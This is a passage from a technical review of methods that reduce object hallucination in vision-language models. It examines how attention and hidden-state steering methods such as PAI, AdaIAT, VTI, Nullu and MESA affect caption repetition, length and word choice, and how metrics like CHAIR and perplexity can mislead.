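| 0.5 | 24.6% | 6.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 62.6% |

The experiment stopped at a strength of 0.7 because the responses had become unbalanced. The recommended strength is only slightly below the level at which captions lose much of their content. If the precision used to calculate F1 is one minus CHAIR-i, object recall fell from about 68% without PAI to 47% at a strength of 0.6.

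This closeness to a steep drop may also explain why the benefit varies between studies. *AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which propose rival methods, both report reruns of PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table compares their CHAIR-s figures with those from three other studies, all obtained with greedy decoding.

| Study | Unmodified | PAI |
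|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46.6% | 24.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 48.2% | 23.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 49.0% | 31.8% |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | 51.6% | 34.5% |
| Jana and colleagues | 47.8% | 44.3% |

In the last study, which limited captions to 140 tokens, object recall also fell from 78.9% to 75.0%. On another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, PAI raised CHAIR-s from 46.6% to 49.0%.

### Repetition in 500 captions

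The most direct measurement of the damage to text quality is in Appendix F of the HaloProbe paper. Zohrabi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images with and without an attention intervention, using the same prompts and greedy decoding settings each time.

| Average per caption | No intervention | Attention intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.48 | 96.18 |
| Different tokens | 53.76 | 49.48 |
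| RE-2 (surplus copies of pairs) | 0.094 | 0.154 |
| Rep-2 (all occurrences of repeated pairs) | 0.165 | 0.260 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.906 | 0.846 |
| Longest repeated span in tokens | 3.23 | 6.98 |

The Rep-2 values come from the first version of the paper. They match the 57% increase the appendix describes and fit its formula. A value of 0.100 also appears for unmodified captions, but it fits neither the increase nor the formula, so it is probably an error rather than the result of a different way of counting.

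The appendix does not name the intervention. PAI is the most likely candidate because it is the only attention method that Zohrabi and colleagues reran for their main comparison. The ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens fell from about 0.59 to 0.51, which is also close to the drop from 0.60 to 0.50 that Zhong and colleagues measured for PAI.

In one example, the unmodified model describes a pan of rice, broccoli and tomatoes. With the intervention, the second sentence of the caption repeats "rice pilaf with rice and" over and over. Repeats of earlier sequences make up 93% of the four-token sequences in that caption, compared with 2% in the unmodified one. In another example, the model keeps saying that the street signs are on a pole. CHAIR would count a repetitive caption like this as a success if it named no false objects.

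Judging by the averages, such extreme loops are probably rare. A caption that grew from 91 tokens to the 512-token limit would add about 420 tokens, so six such captions among 500 would account for the whole increase in average length. They could also explain most of the increase in the longest repeated span. But they would lower the average distinct-2 by only about 0.01, and it fell by 0.06. Unless the intervention shortened many other captions, most of the extra repetition must have been in captions of ordinary length.

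Zohrabi and colleagues find it notable that the damage appeared under greedy decoding, which they say usually suppresses repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found the opposite in tests on GPT-2, where greedy decoding produced loops far more often than sampling did. Unmodified LLaVA does write fairly varied captions under greedy decoding, but this is more likely because the captions are short and describe an image. The mistake about greedy decoding does not affect the comparison, since both sets of captions used it, but the damage may be smaller with sampling.

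### Repeated templates

A caption reported by Jana and colleagues shows the milder repetition. PAI describes two sinks in a bathroom, "one on the left side and the other on the right side", and then two toilets in exactly the same words. The share of repeated four-token sequences rose from about 0.01 to 0.17 for this image, but the image was chosen to illustrate a failure, so the increase does not indicate the average. The unmodified caption mentions only one toilet, so the copied phrase may have produced a false count. CHAIR would not detect such an error, because a toilet is in the picture.

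Zheng and colleagues saw the same repetition in a PAI caption of a harbour. The caption lists a red and white boat and two blue and white ones, places some boats closer to the shore, and then repeats both points in the next paragraph. But it omits the "few people" that the unmodified model invented.

Similar captions appear in the original PAI paper as examples of success. One states four times that a train is parked. Another twice places a bench in the centre of the picture and twice mentions the trees and bushes behind it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4V rate the accuracy and detail of captions for 50 images. With PAI, LLaVA's accuracy score rose from 5.62 to 6.46 out of 10 and its detail score from 5.24 to 5.36. They did not ask GPT-4V to assess fluency or repetition.

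Zheng and colleagues added a fluency score to a very similar prompt and told GPT-4o to mark down excessive repetition. PAI scored 7.38 for fluency and the unmodified model scored 7.56, a small difference that could be chance with only 50 images. The detail score fell much more, from 6.18 to 5.47, which contradicts the researchers' suggestion that repetition inflates PAI's detail score.

### AdaIAT raises attention to the written text

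Zhong and colleagues attribute the repetition to PAI shifting attention away from the text. They think the model then attends too little to what it has written and describes the most prominent object again. They therefore amplify attention to the words already written, which they call $T_p$, and not to the image.

They arrived at this idea by comparing 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object tokens in captions of 10,000 images. Attention to the image was 1 to 1.5 times as high for real objects as for hallucinated ones, while average attention per written token was 1.5 to 2.5 times as high. The second gap may come partly from position, because real objects tend to appear early, when attention to the text is divided among fewer tokens. Zhong and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal positions, so the gap is weak evidence that attention to the text prevents hallucination, and the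 results of the intervention are better evidence.

The simple version, IAT (Increased Attention to Generated Text), applies PAI's attention formula to the written tokens in layers 5 to 18. The adaptive version, AdaIAT, first checks whether a layer is paying the text too little attention. Its threshold is halfway between the average attention during hallucinated objects and the average during real ones. If attention is below the threshold, AdaIAT increases the weight A of each written token i after softmax:

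$$A'_i=(1+\alpha M)\,A_i,\qquad M=\frac{\text{average attention to the text for real objects}}{\text{average attention to the text for hallucinated objects}}$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. M is calculated separately for each attention head, so heads with a larger gap between real and hallucinated objects receive a larger boost. For LLaVA, α is 6, which is a strong intervention. In a head where M is 2, each written token's weight is multiplied by 13 before rescaling. If those tokens together had 10% of the head's attention, they would end up with 59%.

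The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 MSCOCO images include HGAI, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025. HGAI also amplifies attention to the image, mainly in regions that several attention heads highlight.

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 for objects | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.0% | 13.3% | 77.9% | 0.60 |
| PAI | 31.8% | 7.8% | 77.7% | 0.50 |
| HGAI | 31.4% | 6.9% | 78.3% | 0.50 |
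| IAT | 29.8% | 9.0% | 76.8% | 0.61 |
| AdaIAT | 31.4% | 8.3% | 79.4% | 0.60 |

With all four methods, about 30% of captions still contained a false object, but only the two methods that amplify attention to the image made the captions less diverse. With PAI and HGAI, distinct-1 fell across the captions generally, which again suggests mild repetition in many captions rather than severe loops in a few. In a test on 2,000 images with a wider range of objects, distinct-1 was 0.61 for both the unmodified model and AdaIAT, 0.53 for HGAI and 0.51 for PAI. AdaIAT also had the lowest hallucination rate in that test, at 25.2% of object mentions, against 26.6% for PAI and 29.2% for the unmodified model.

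Distinct-1 only counts single words, so it can miss a repeated phrase if the rest of the caption is varied. A third test, on 400 images, therefore also used Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts or sentences in a set overlap. Self-BLEU rose from 0.058 to 0.242 with PAI but only to 0.071 with AdaIAT. The small increase with AdaIAT means that the method may not be entirely free of repetition.

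The damage also depends on the model. On Janus-Pro-7B, a newer model, PAI lowered CHAIR-s from 25.8% to 20.4%, while distinct-1 fell only from 0.62 to 0.61. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PAI barely changed either score. Amplifying attention to the image therefore does not always cause noticeable repetition. AdaIAT had the lowest CHAIR-s on both models, at 19.0% and 28.4%, and a slightly higher distinct-1 than the unmodified output.

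### Why more attention to the text did not cause more copying

Attending to earlier text gives a model information about what it has already written. A model trained mostly on text that moves from one point to the next can use that information to continue with something new. AdaIAT therefore need not increase repetition, even though a model also copies earlier phrases by attending to them.

AdaIAT's formula also does little to encourage copying. Within a head, it multiplies the weights of all written tokens by the same factor, so it does not favour the token that followed a phrase the last time it appeared. It also has little effect on a head that is already copying. If 90% of the head's attention is on the text, a factor of 13 raises this only to 99%. And if a loop increased a layer's attention to the text, the threshold would switch the method off. These explanations follow from the formula,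 but Zhong and colleagues did not test them by measuring the heads that copy.

Too much attention to the text makes captions repetitive. Raising the strength of IAT from 0.8 to 1 lowered distinct-1 from 0.61 to 0.52. Applying IAT to layers 5 to 31 instead of 5 to 18 lowered it to 0.036, or fewer than four different words in every hundred. Judging by CHAIR alone would have favored the wider range of layers, which had by far the best CHAIR-s in the study (1.1%), even though it ruined the captions and lowered the F1 for objects to 30.3%.

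### What sets off the repetition

Difficulty in stopping does not explain most of PAI's repetition. Average length rose by only 5% in the HaloProbe test, and the harbour, train and bench captions all end. In the rice caption, the loop begins in the second sentence, well before the point where the unmodified caption ended, so the failure to stop is a result of the loop. The best example of a failure to stop leading to repetition comes from a different model, Shikra. With PAI, it describes an elephant, inserts a paragraph break, and starts describing the elephant again.

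With PAI, the model repeats itself by copying templates. The longest repeated span more than doubled on average, and the bathroom caption reuses a whole phrase. Once a phrase has appeared twice, self-reinforcement can make a third copy more likely. But the unmodified model can also copy, so self-reinforcement does not explain why PAI makes it copy more often.

The data best support disturbed attention as the explanation for the repetition. IAT and PAI use the same formula and reached similar hallucination rates on the same model, but distinct-1 was 0.61 with IAT, which amplifies attention to the text, and 0.50 with PAI, which amplifies attention to the image. AdaIAT removed about as many false objects without making captions repetitive, which counts against the idea that captions must become repetitive once the model has fewer of them to add. IAT collapsed at high strength, which suggests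 that a large enough shift of attention in either direction can break the text.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because PAI also includes the contrast with an image-free prediction and the two methods act on different layers. The contrast is probably a minor factor, since it changed LLaVA's hallucination rate only slightly, but Liu and colleagues did not measure its effect on repetition. It is also unclear whether the harm comes from the text losing attention or from the way PAI redistributes attention within the image. Chen and colleagues found that some background patches draw a lot of attention although they contain nothing relevant, and PAI amplifies these along with the rest of the image. Their method, HAVAE, amplifies attention to the image only in heads that mostly avoid such patches. It lowered CHAIR-s on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 18.2%, with an F1 of 76.7%. Measuring repetition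 with HAVAE and PAI at equal total attention to the image would help separate the two causes.

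## VTI, Nullu and captions that change length

Methods that amplify attention to the image can make captions longer and more repetitive, while methods that change a model's hidden states can make them shorter. VTI (Visual and Textual Intervention) adds fixed directions to the hidden states while the model runs, and Nullu edits the model's weights so that certain directions no longer have an effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* that VTI shortens captions and that Nullu changes how often common and rare words appear in them. A shorter caption has fewer chances to contain an error, so VTI could lower CHAIR without making the model better at telling real objects from false ones.

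### How VTI adds a direction

VTI uses one direction to steer the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into features, and another to steer the language model that writes the caption. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. They noticed that about 15% of the encoder's features change a lot when slight noise is added to the image. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, while noise alone tended to increase it. But averaging requires many runs for every new image and loses detail, so they measured how it changed the features of 50 example images and reused that change for all others.

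For each example, the program hides random patches of the image several times, averages the resulting hidden states and subtracts the hidden states for the intact image. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most.

The text direction comes from pairs of captions for the same image, one accurate and one that a GPT model rewrote to include hallucinations. Liu and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of each caption, subtract the hallucinated version from the accurate one, and apply PCA again. VTI then shifts the hidden states h in every layer of both networks:

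$$h_{\text{vision}}\leftarrow h_{\text{vision}}+\alpha\,d_{\text{vision}}\qquad h_{\text{text}}\leftarrow h_{\text{text}}+\beta\,d_{\text{text}}$$

The steering strengths α and β lie between 0.1 and 1.

Taking the text direction from the last token may affect caption length. The caption is complete at that point, so the model would normally choose the EOS token next. If the final states of accurate and hallucinated captions give EOS different probabilities, the text direction will include some of that difference, and VTI will add it at every token. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this.

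In the original test on LLaVA-1.5, which used beam search, captions did become somewhat shorter:

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% | 102.2 |
| Image direction only | 43.2% | 12.7% | 78.6% | 93.4 |
| Text direction only | 41.0% | 12.9% | 78.3% | 92.2 |
| Both (VTI) | 35.8% | 11.1% | 76.8% | 93.8 |

Liu and colleagues describe producing shorter text as an "unremarkable" way to reduce hallucination. They argue that using both directions avoids this, because it produced longer captions than using one direction did at a similar hallucination rate. All three versions still shortened the captions by 8% to 10%, but recall rose, so the shorter captions did not mention fewer real objects.

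### How Nullu removes a subspace

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also starts from pairs of accurate and hallucinated descriptions. At each layer, the method averages the hidden states over all the tokens of each description and subtracts the accurate average from the hallucinated one. The differences form a matrix with one row per pair. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the differences. Yang and colleagues call the subspace spanned by these directions the HalluSpace.

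If the columns of V are these directions, W is a weight matrix and I is the identity matrix, the edited weights are

$$W'=(I-VV^{\top})\,W$$

The part of the input that lies in the subspace no longer affects the edited layer's output. For LLaVA-1.5, the best results came from removing four directions in each of layers 16 to 32.

Nullu makes a large change only to states with a large component in the subspace it removes, while VTI makes the same change to every state. In a two-dimensional example where Nullu removes the horizontal direction, the states (3, 4) and (0.5, 4) both become (0, 4). VTI might instead shift both states left by 1, to (2, 4) and (−0.5, 4).

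Nullu edits the model before it starts generating text, so strictly speaking it is not a decoding-time intervention. The edit has the same effect as removing the directions at every token, and it adds no running time.

With captions limited to 64 tokens, Nullu lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 20.4% to 15.2%. BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions, hardly changed (15.72 and 15.69). The limit cuts most of LLaVA's captions short, so this test reveals little about their natural length.

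### A smaller disadvantage for the EOS token

Zhang and colleagues ran VTI on LLaVA-1.5 at several strengths. As the strength rose, CHAIR-s fell and the captions became shorter. In their main comparison, with greedy decoding, average length fell from 98.7 to 80.3 tokens, CHAIR-s from 48.8% to 40.7% and object recall from 77.7% to 75.1%.

To find out why the captions ended earlier, they gave the model the same text with and without VTI and compared the logits at every step t. They calculated the EOS margin, which is the lead of the best other token y over EOS:

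$$\text{margin}_t=\max_{y\neq\text{EOS}} z_t(y)-z_t(\text{EOS})$$

Greedy decoding ends the caption when this margin becomes negative. The margin was consistently smaller with VTI. The preceding text was the same with and without VTI, so the difference must come from the intervention.

A smaller margin between EOS and the best token matters only where the caption could plausibly end. In the middle of a sentence, EOS might trail by 12, and cutting that to 10 would change nothing. After a full stop, it might trail by only 1, so the same reduction of 2 would put it ahead and end the caption. VTI therefore has the opposite effect from an intervention that lowers the EOS logit.

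Zhang and colleagues conclude that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early rather than correcting them. The margin is good evidence of why the captions are shorter, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in hallucination comes from their length.

### The arithmetic of shorter captions

Suppose that each object mention has a probability q of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a caption with n mentions contains at least one false object is

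$$P(\text{at least one error})=1-(1-q)^n$$

If q is 5%, a caption with ten mentions has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with five mentions has a 23% chance. Cutting every caption from ten mentions to five would therefore lower CHAIR-s by almost half. CHAIR-i would stay at 5%, because the model would be no more accurate per mention.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of how much VTI gains from shortening captions. If errors were independent and equally likely throughout a caption, a change in average length from L to L′ would change CHAIR-s from C to

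$$C'=1-(1-C)^{L'/L}$$

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, shorter captions alone would lower CHAIR-s from 48.8% to about 42.0%, close to the 40.7% they observed with VTI. In the original test, shorter captions alone would lower CHAIR-s only from 51.0% to 48.0%, while the observed value was 35.8%. Early stopping could therefore explain most of VTI's benefit in Zhang and colleagues' test but only about a fifth of it in the original, so their conclusion is too broad as a general account of VTI.

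VTI may not shorten captions on every model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-VL in *REVIS*. With a limit of 64 tokens, the share of captions containing a false object (CHAIR-s) fell from 14% to 9%, but with a limit of 512 it rose from 31% to 35%. At the higher limit, the share of object mentions that were false (CHAIR-i) still fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.5%. This suggests that the captions named more objects or that the errors were spread over more captions.

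Shorter captions can also be less accurate per mention. In the *BTS* experiments, subtracting an image-free prediction at every step shortened captions from 83.6 to 69.8 words but significantly increased CHAIR-i. *EVA-Cap* (2026) reports a similar result for a video captioning model. Adding a precision reward during training shortened the descriptions and reduced total hallucination, but the length-adjusted hallucination rate rose from 8.1 to 8.9 per 1,000 and the model missed more events.

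Researchers have tried several corrections for length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts false object mentions per 100 tokens:

$$100\times\frac{\text{false object mentions in all captions}}{\text{tokens in all captions}}$$

Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 makes about 1.1 false mentions per 100 tokens. Filler lowers this rate even when the number of false mentions stays the same. A 100-token caption with one false mention has a rate of 1.0. If the caption then repeated itself until it reached 512 tokens, without naming the false object again, its rate would fall to 0.2.

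*Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) instead cuts all captions to their first 64 tokens before calculating CHAIR. Its hidden-state steering method, CAS, still had a lower CHAIR-s than the unmodified output on all four models tested, and object F1 did not fall. Cutting the captions removes most of the advantage of stopping early, but it also removes the later text, where hallucinations are more common. Adding object recall does not fully correct for length, because a method can trade precision for recall by changing how much the model writes, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out.

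### A study that halved LLaVA's captions

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) report caption lengths particularly clearly in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They searched LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads for those that attended less to the image around hallucinated objects than around real ones. They disabled these candidates one at a time and selected the 32 that most affected the probability of hallucinated words.

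They made two changes involving these heads. One was an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which they trained to favour captions written by people over the model's own hallucinated captions. The other was a decoding-time controller that lowers the logits of object words when the selected heads pay too little attention to the image. If g is the share of their attention that goes to the image, the change for object words is

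$$10\times\min(0,\;g-0.08)$$

The controller can therefore lower a logit by at most 0.8. The results for 400 images were:

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Controller only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

With both changes, object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The adapter shortened the captions because the human-written captions in the training data are much shorter than LLaVA's. The controller left the length almost unchanged, but its effect on CHAIR-i was not statistically significant.

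By the length formula, cutting the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words would lower CHAIR-s to about 20%, below the observed 23%. The formula probably overstates the effect here, because the short captions kept about nine-tenths of the original object recall in half as many words. Even so, the fall in CHAIR-s alone cannot show that the model became more accurate.

To examine this, Sandhu and colleagues compared the unmodified model and the combined method with the same token limits:

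| Token limit | CHAIR-s, unmodified → both | CHAIR-i, unmodified → both | Words, unmodified → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% → 21.5% | 10.7% → 9.1% | 49.5 → 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5% → 23.0% | 13.8% → 9.6% | 60.8 → 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3% → 21.5% | 17.9% → 9.2% | 84.2 → 43.7 |

They argue that shorter captions cannot explain the whole reduction, because CHAIR-s is lower at every token limit. But they acknowledge that an equal limit does not produce equal lengths. With a 64-token limit, the unmodified captions were still almost twice as long as the modified ones.

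Caption lengths are closer when the two versions of LLaVA are compared at different token limits. With a 128-token limit, LLaVA with the combined method wrote 43.7 words on average and had a CHAIR-s of 21.5%. With a 64-token limit, unmodified LLaVA wrote 49.5 words and had a CHAIR-s of 28.0%. The difference is 6.5 points in CHAIR-s and 1.5 points in CHAIR-i. When both had the 128-token limit, the CHAIR-s difference was almost 30 points. The method may well make LLaVA somewhat more accurate, but length accounts for much of its apparent advantage.

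CHAIR-i also depends on caption length. In the unmodified results, it rose from 10.7% to 17.9% as the limit increased, because the later parts of the captions contained a higher proportion of false objects. A method could therefore lower CHAIR-i just by removing the end of each caption.

Another control tested whether the choice of heads mattered. On 200 images, an adapter trained in the same way on random heads had a CHAIR-s of 40.0%, the same as the unmodified model, while the adapter on the selected heads had 10.0%. The choice of heads clearly matters, but part of the improvement could come from a change in caption length. Sandhu and colleagues say the most important missing control is a fully length-matched comparison with human ratings of caption quality. In their kitchen example, the combined method removes an invented oven and keeps the refrigerator and sink, but the caption is less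 fluent.

### Losing real objects

Strong steering can remove mentions of real objects along with false ones. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this while developing DARES (Dynamic Discrepancy-Aware Residual Steering), the method presented in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*. DARES calculates a new steering direction for every token and layer from the image features the model is attending to. A second component adjusts each dimension of that direction to suit the model's current state. A gate turns the steering on only when the model's attention to the image has shifted far enough from what it was when the model read the prompt.

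Adding these components one at a time on LLaVA-1.5 gave the following results on AMBER, where Cover is the counterpart to object recall:

| Version | Captions with a hallucination | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Steering direction only | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| Direction and adjustment | 4.6% | 28.2% |
| Full method, with the gate | 22.9% | 50.3% |

The steering direction alone removed most of the hallucinations, but it also removed about two-thirds of the real objects from the captions. Adding the gate restored the real objects and many of the false ones. Hu and colleagues rank methods by the average of three hallucination scores, which was 2.3 without the gate and 9.3 with it. That ranking would favour the version without the gate, despite the real objects it leaves out.

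Raising the strength of the full method also reduced hallucination but lowered coverage. The safe range of strengths differs between models. With the chosen settings, Cover hardly changed on LLaVA-1.5 but fell from 64.8% to 56.4% on Qwen2.5-VL.

At still higher strengths, the text can break down. Wu and colleagues steered hidden states along the difference between a model's states with and without an image. At a strength of about 0.7, CHAIR fell to zero because the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing. They attribute the collapse to overlap between this direction and another that represents guessing without an image. Their method, REVIS, removes the overlap and steers just one layer, only when a measure of risk passes a threshold. Without the threshold, LLaVA-1.5 still fell into endless loops.

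CAS also made LLaVA-1.5 more repetitive in a test that used only one of the method's two steering directions. At the strongest setting in the direction that reduces hallucination, CHAIR-s fell from 57.6% to 35.4%, while the repetition score rose from 1.7 to 5.3. On Shikra, CHAIR-s fell from 61.0% to 36.8% and the repetition score stayed at 0.4. Hidden-state steering can therefore reduce hallucination without increasing repetition, but a setting that does so in one model may make another more repetitive.

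Wu and colleagues also found that VTI lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about images, from 70.2 to 56.4. The largest drops were in text generation (59.0 to 37.8) and knowledge (58.6 to 39.9), while mathematics rose from 72.7 to 76.9. VTI may make the model end its answers too early, which would affect mathematics less because a mathematical answer can be very short. It could also disrupt the model's knowledge.

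### Nullu keeps the length but changes the words

Nullu barely affected length in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, with an average of 97.8 tokens compared with 98.7 for the unmodified model. It did change the distribution of word frequencies. In ordinary text, the frequency f of a word falls roughly as a power of its rank r, a pattern known as Zipf's law:

$$f(r)\propto r^{-s}$$

On logarithmic axes, this gives a straight line with a slope of −s. If s is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. If s is 0.9, the line is flatter and that word occurs about an eighth as often.

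Nullu's captions had a flatter curve than the unmodified captions, with fewer of the most common tokens and more rare ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could lead to overly specific claims and more hallucination. In one of their examples, a Nullu caption gives a precise but wrong time for a clock. CHAIR-s still fell from 48.8% to 44.8% in their test, so any increase in false detail did not cancel Nullu's benefit for the objects that CHAIR counts.

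The flatter curve is also mild evidence against widespread repetition, because repetition usually makes a few tokens more common, which makes the curve steeper. But the curve is an average, so it cannot rule out occasional loops.

### MESA's two training objectives

Zhang and colleagues attribute the side effects of steering to entangled directions, which change how the model writes as well as how much it hallucinates. They argue that random damage to an image affects both, so a direction derived from that damage will too. This explanation fits VTI's image direction better than its text direction or Nullu's subspace, both of which come from edited captions. Edited captions could also mix several changes, but the argument about damaged images is not evidence that they do.

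Their method, MESA, uses a small neural network to alter the image tokens in a controlled way, to make the model more prone to hallucinate while changing as little else as possible. The network learns from the model's predictions for the original image and for five degraded inputs: a noisy image, one with hidden patches, a blurred one, one cut into shuffled pieces, and text with no image.

The first training objective brings the prediction with the controlled change, P_changed, close to the predictions from the degraded inputs:

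$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hall}}=\sum_k w_k\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{changed}}\,\|\,P_{\text{degraded},k})$$

The weight w_k is larger for inputs that move the prediction further from the original. The second objective keeps the changed prediction close to the original one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}=\text{KL}(P_{\text{changed}}\,\|\,P_{\text{original}})$$

This second comparison leaves out the five most probable tokens so that they can change. Training minimizes the sum of the two objectives. Zhang and colleagues then subtract the hidden states produced by the changed image tokens from the ordinary ones, use PCA to extract a direction for each layer, and add it while the model writes, with a strength of 1.4 for captions.

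The results for 1,000 images on LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

With MESA, the EOS margin and the Zipf curve stayed close to those of the unmodified model. By the length formula, shortening captions by 5% would lower CHAIR-s only to about 47%, so length cannot explain most of the improvement. The Qwen-VL results are even clearer, since CHAIR-s fell from 38.7% to 29.0% while recall stayed at 72.7% and average length rose from 82.4 to 83.7.

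MESA did not preserve caption length as well when LLaVA sampled its words. Across five sampling settings, captions became 8% to 10% shorter and recall fell by one to four points, though CHAIR-s still fell by 11 to 16 points. Raising the strength from 1.4 to 1.6 under greedy decoding significantly reduced recall.

Training with each objective alone produced an unexpected result:

| Training objective | CHAIR-s | Object recall | Average length |
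|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination only | 46.4% | 79.3% | 104.4 |
| Preservation only | 41.6% | 75.6% | 93.8 |
| Both | 31.0% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

The objective meant to preserve behaviour reduced hallucination more than the objective meant to target hallucination. It also didn't clearly preserve length. Without it, captions were 5.7 tokens longer than the unmodified ones, and with it they were 5.2 tokens shorter. Combining the two objectives worked best, but the results don't support the idea that one controls hallucination while the other protects the writing.

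The preservation objective also applies only to the predictions for the first token of each caption, where EOS is very unlikely. The five tokens it excludes hold about 85% of the probability in the unmodified model and include the one that greedy decoding picks. The objective therefore does not guarantee the stable EOS margin that Zhang and colleagues observed in their tests.

### Is the unmodified output the right target?

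Zhang and colleagues treat changes in length and word frequency as damage. This is useful for finding side effects, particularly when the prompt asks for a detailed description, but it relies on the unmodified model's captions having a suitable length and choice of words.

*Less is More* (2024) argues that models learn to match the length of their training captions and so write more than they can reliably perceive. When a model leans towards ending a caption, the text may already cover what the model can see. An intervention that makes EOS more likely at that point may therefore be correcting the learned habit of writing too much.

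When Sandhu and colleagues raised the token limit from 80 to 128, unmodified captions grew from 60.8 to 84.2 words and CHAIR-i rose from 13.8% to 17.9%. If object mentions grew in proportion to words, about 29% of the mentions in the added text were false, roughly twice the rate in the earlier text. A user who needs reliable descriptions would probably prefer the shorter caption, but someone searching for every possible object might prefer the longer one.

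In the original test of VTI, captions became shorter and object recall rose, but in the test by Zhang and colleagues, captions became much shorter and recall fell by 2.6 points. A more direct test would cut each unmodified caption to the length of the modified one and count the new real objects and the false objects in the part removed.

The case against preserving word frequencies is stronger, because Nullu's change to them was partly intentional. Yang and colleagues translated the directions they removed into words and found common ones such as "background" and "middle". These overlapped with the words LLaVA used most often when the image was distorted, which suggests that they reflect the language model's expectations more than the picture. VCD also made such words less frequent.

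One example in the Nullu paper is a painting of a dog in a Renaissance-style dress. Unmodified LLaVA invents chairs, a dining table, a bowl, a clock and a person. With Nullu, the model describes the mountains and river behind the dog. Here, replacing common words with rarer ones makes the caption more accurate. MESA also reduces hallucinated words most for common objects, including chairs, cars and people.

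MESA can remove many of these words and leave the Zipf curve almost the same, because the curve doesn't record which word holds which rank. Swapping "chair" and "bench" throughout the captions would change what they describe but not the curve. Comparing curves therefore doesn't show that the model's word choice is unchanged when they are similar, or that the text is worse when they differ.

Measures of length and word frequency can also miss repetition. In one example, MESA's caption describes a tree and a bus in a yard. It contains no false objects and is only slightly shorter than the unmodified model's caption, which mentioned a car that wasn't there. But it states twice that there is grass in the yard and adds that the bus is "a large vehicle". Counting repeated n-grams and distinct real objects would show whether MESA often replaces hallucinated objects with repetition.

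## A test of fluency measures on steered text models

Repetition counts and perplexity are easy to compute, but they are useful only if they match readers' judgments of which texts are well written. In June 2026, Macocco and colleagues tested this on text models that they had steered towards a topic or away from toxic language. Perplexity, the usual check on fluency in steering research, had a rank correlation of zero with judged fluency. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. The experiments did not involve hallucination, but papers on hallucination use similar interventions and often the same measures.

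### Sixty concepts and five methods

The test covered SmolLM3-3B and the versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It included a base form of each model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned form, also trained to respond to requests.

The first task was to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrot, sock, kidney or golf, into the text. The prompts were 100 short requests that mentioned none of the concepts, such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a story". For every combination of model, method and concept, the model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. It sampled from the most probable tokens (top-p of 0.6) without a repetition penalty, which would have discouraged loops. The second task was to remove toxicity from answers to prompts designed to provoke it.

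| Method | How it works on the first task |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction such as "You are an expert of X" |
| Fine-tuning | Trains a small set of extra weights on 400 sentences about the concept |
| ITI (inference-time intervention) | Adds a direction taken from a classifier that separates texts with and without the concept |
| CAA (contrastive activation addition) | Adds the average difference between hidden states for the two kinds of text |
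| Linear AcT | Rescales and shifts the hidden states so that their distribution resembles the one for texts with the concept |

The last three are activation steering methods. For the second task, these methods used toxic and harmless texts, while fine-tuning used toxic prompts followed by harmless continuations.

A larger model, OLMo2-32B, rated each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the prompt and whether it was fluent. Macocco and colleagues compared these ratings with measures that take less computation, including perplexity, which they calculated with a separate model, OLMo2-13B.

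### Strong steering, repetitive text

When steering added the concept to a base model's text, it usually lowered fluency and made the model ignore the prompt. Much of the loss in fluency came from repetition within a single continuation. For example, when Linear AcT steered SmolLM3 toward the concept "carrot", the model repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced adding the concept with keeping the text fluent. Steering was less effective on larger models.

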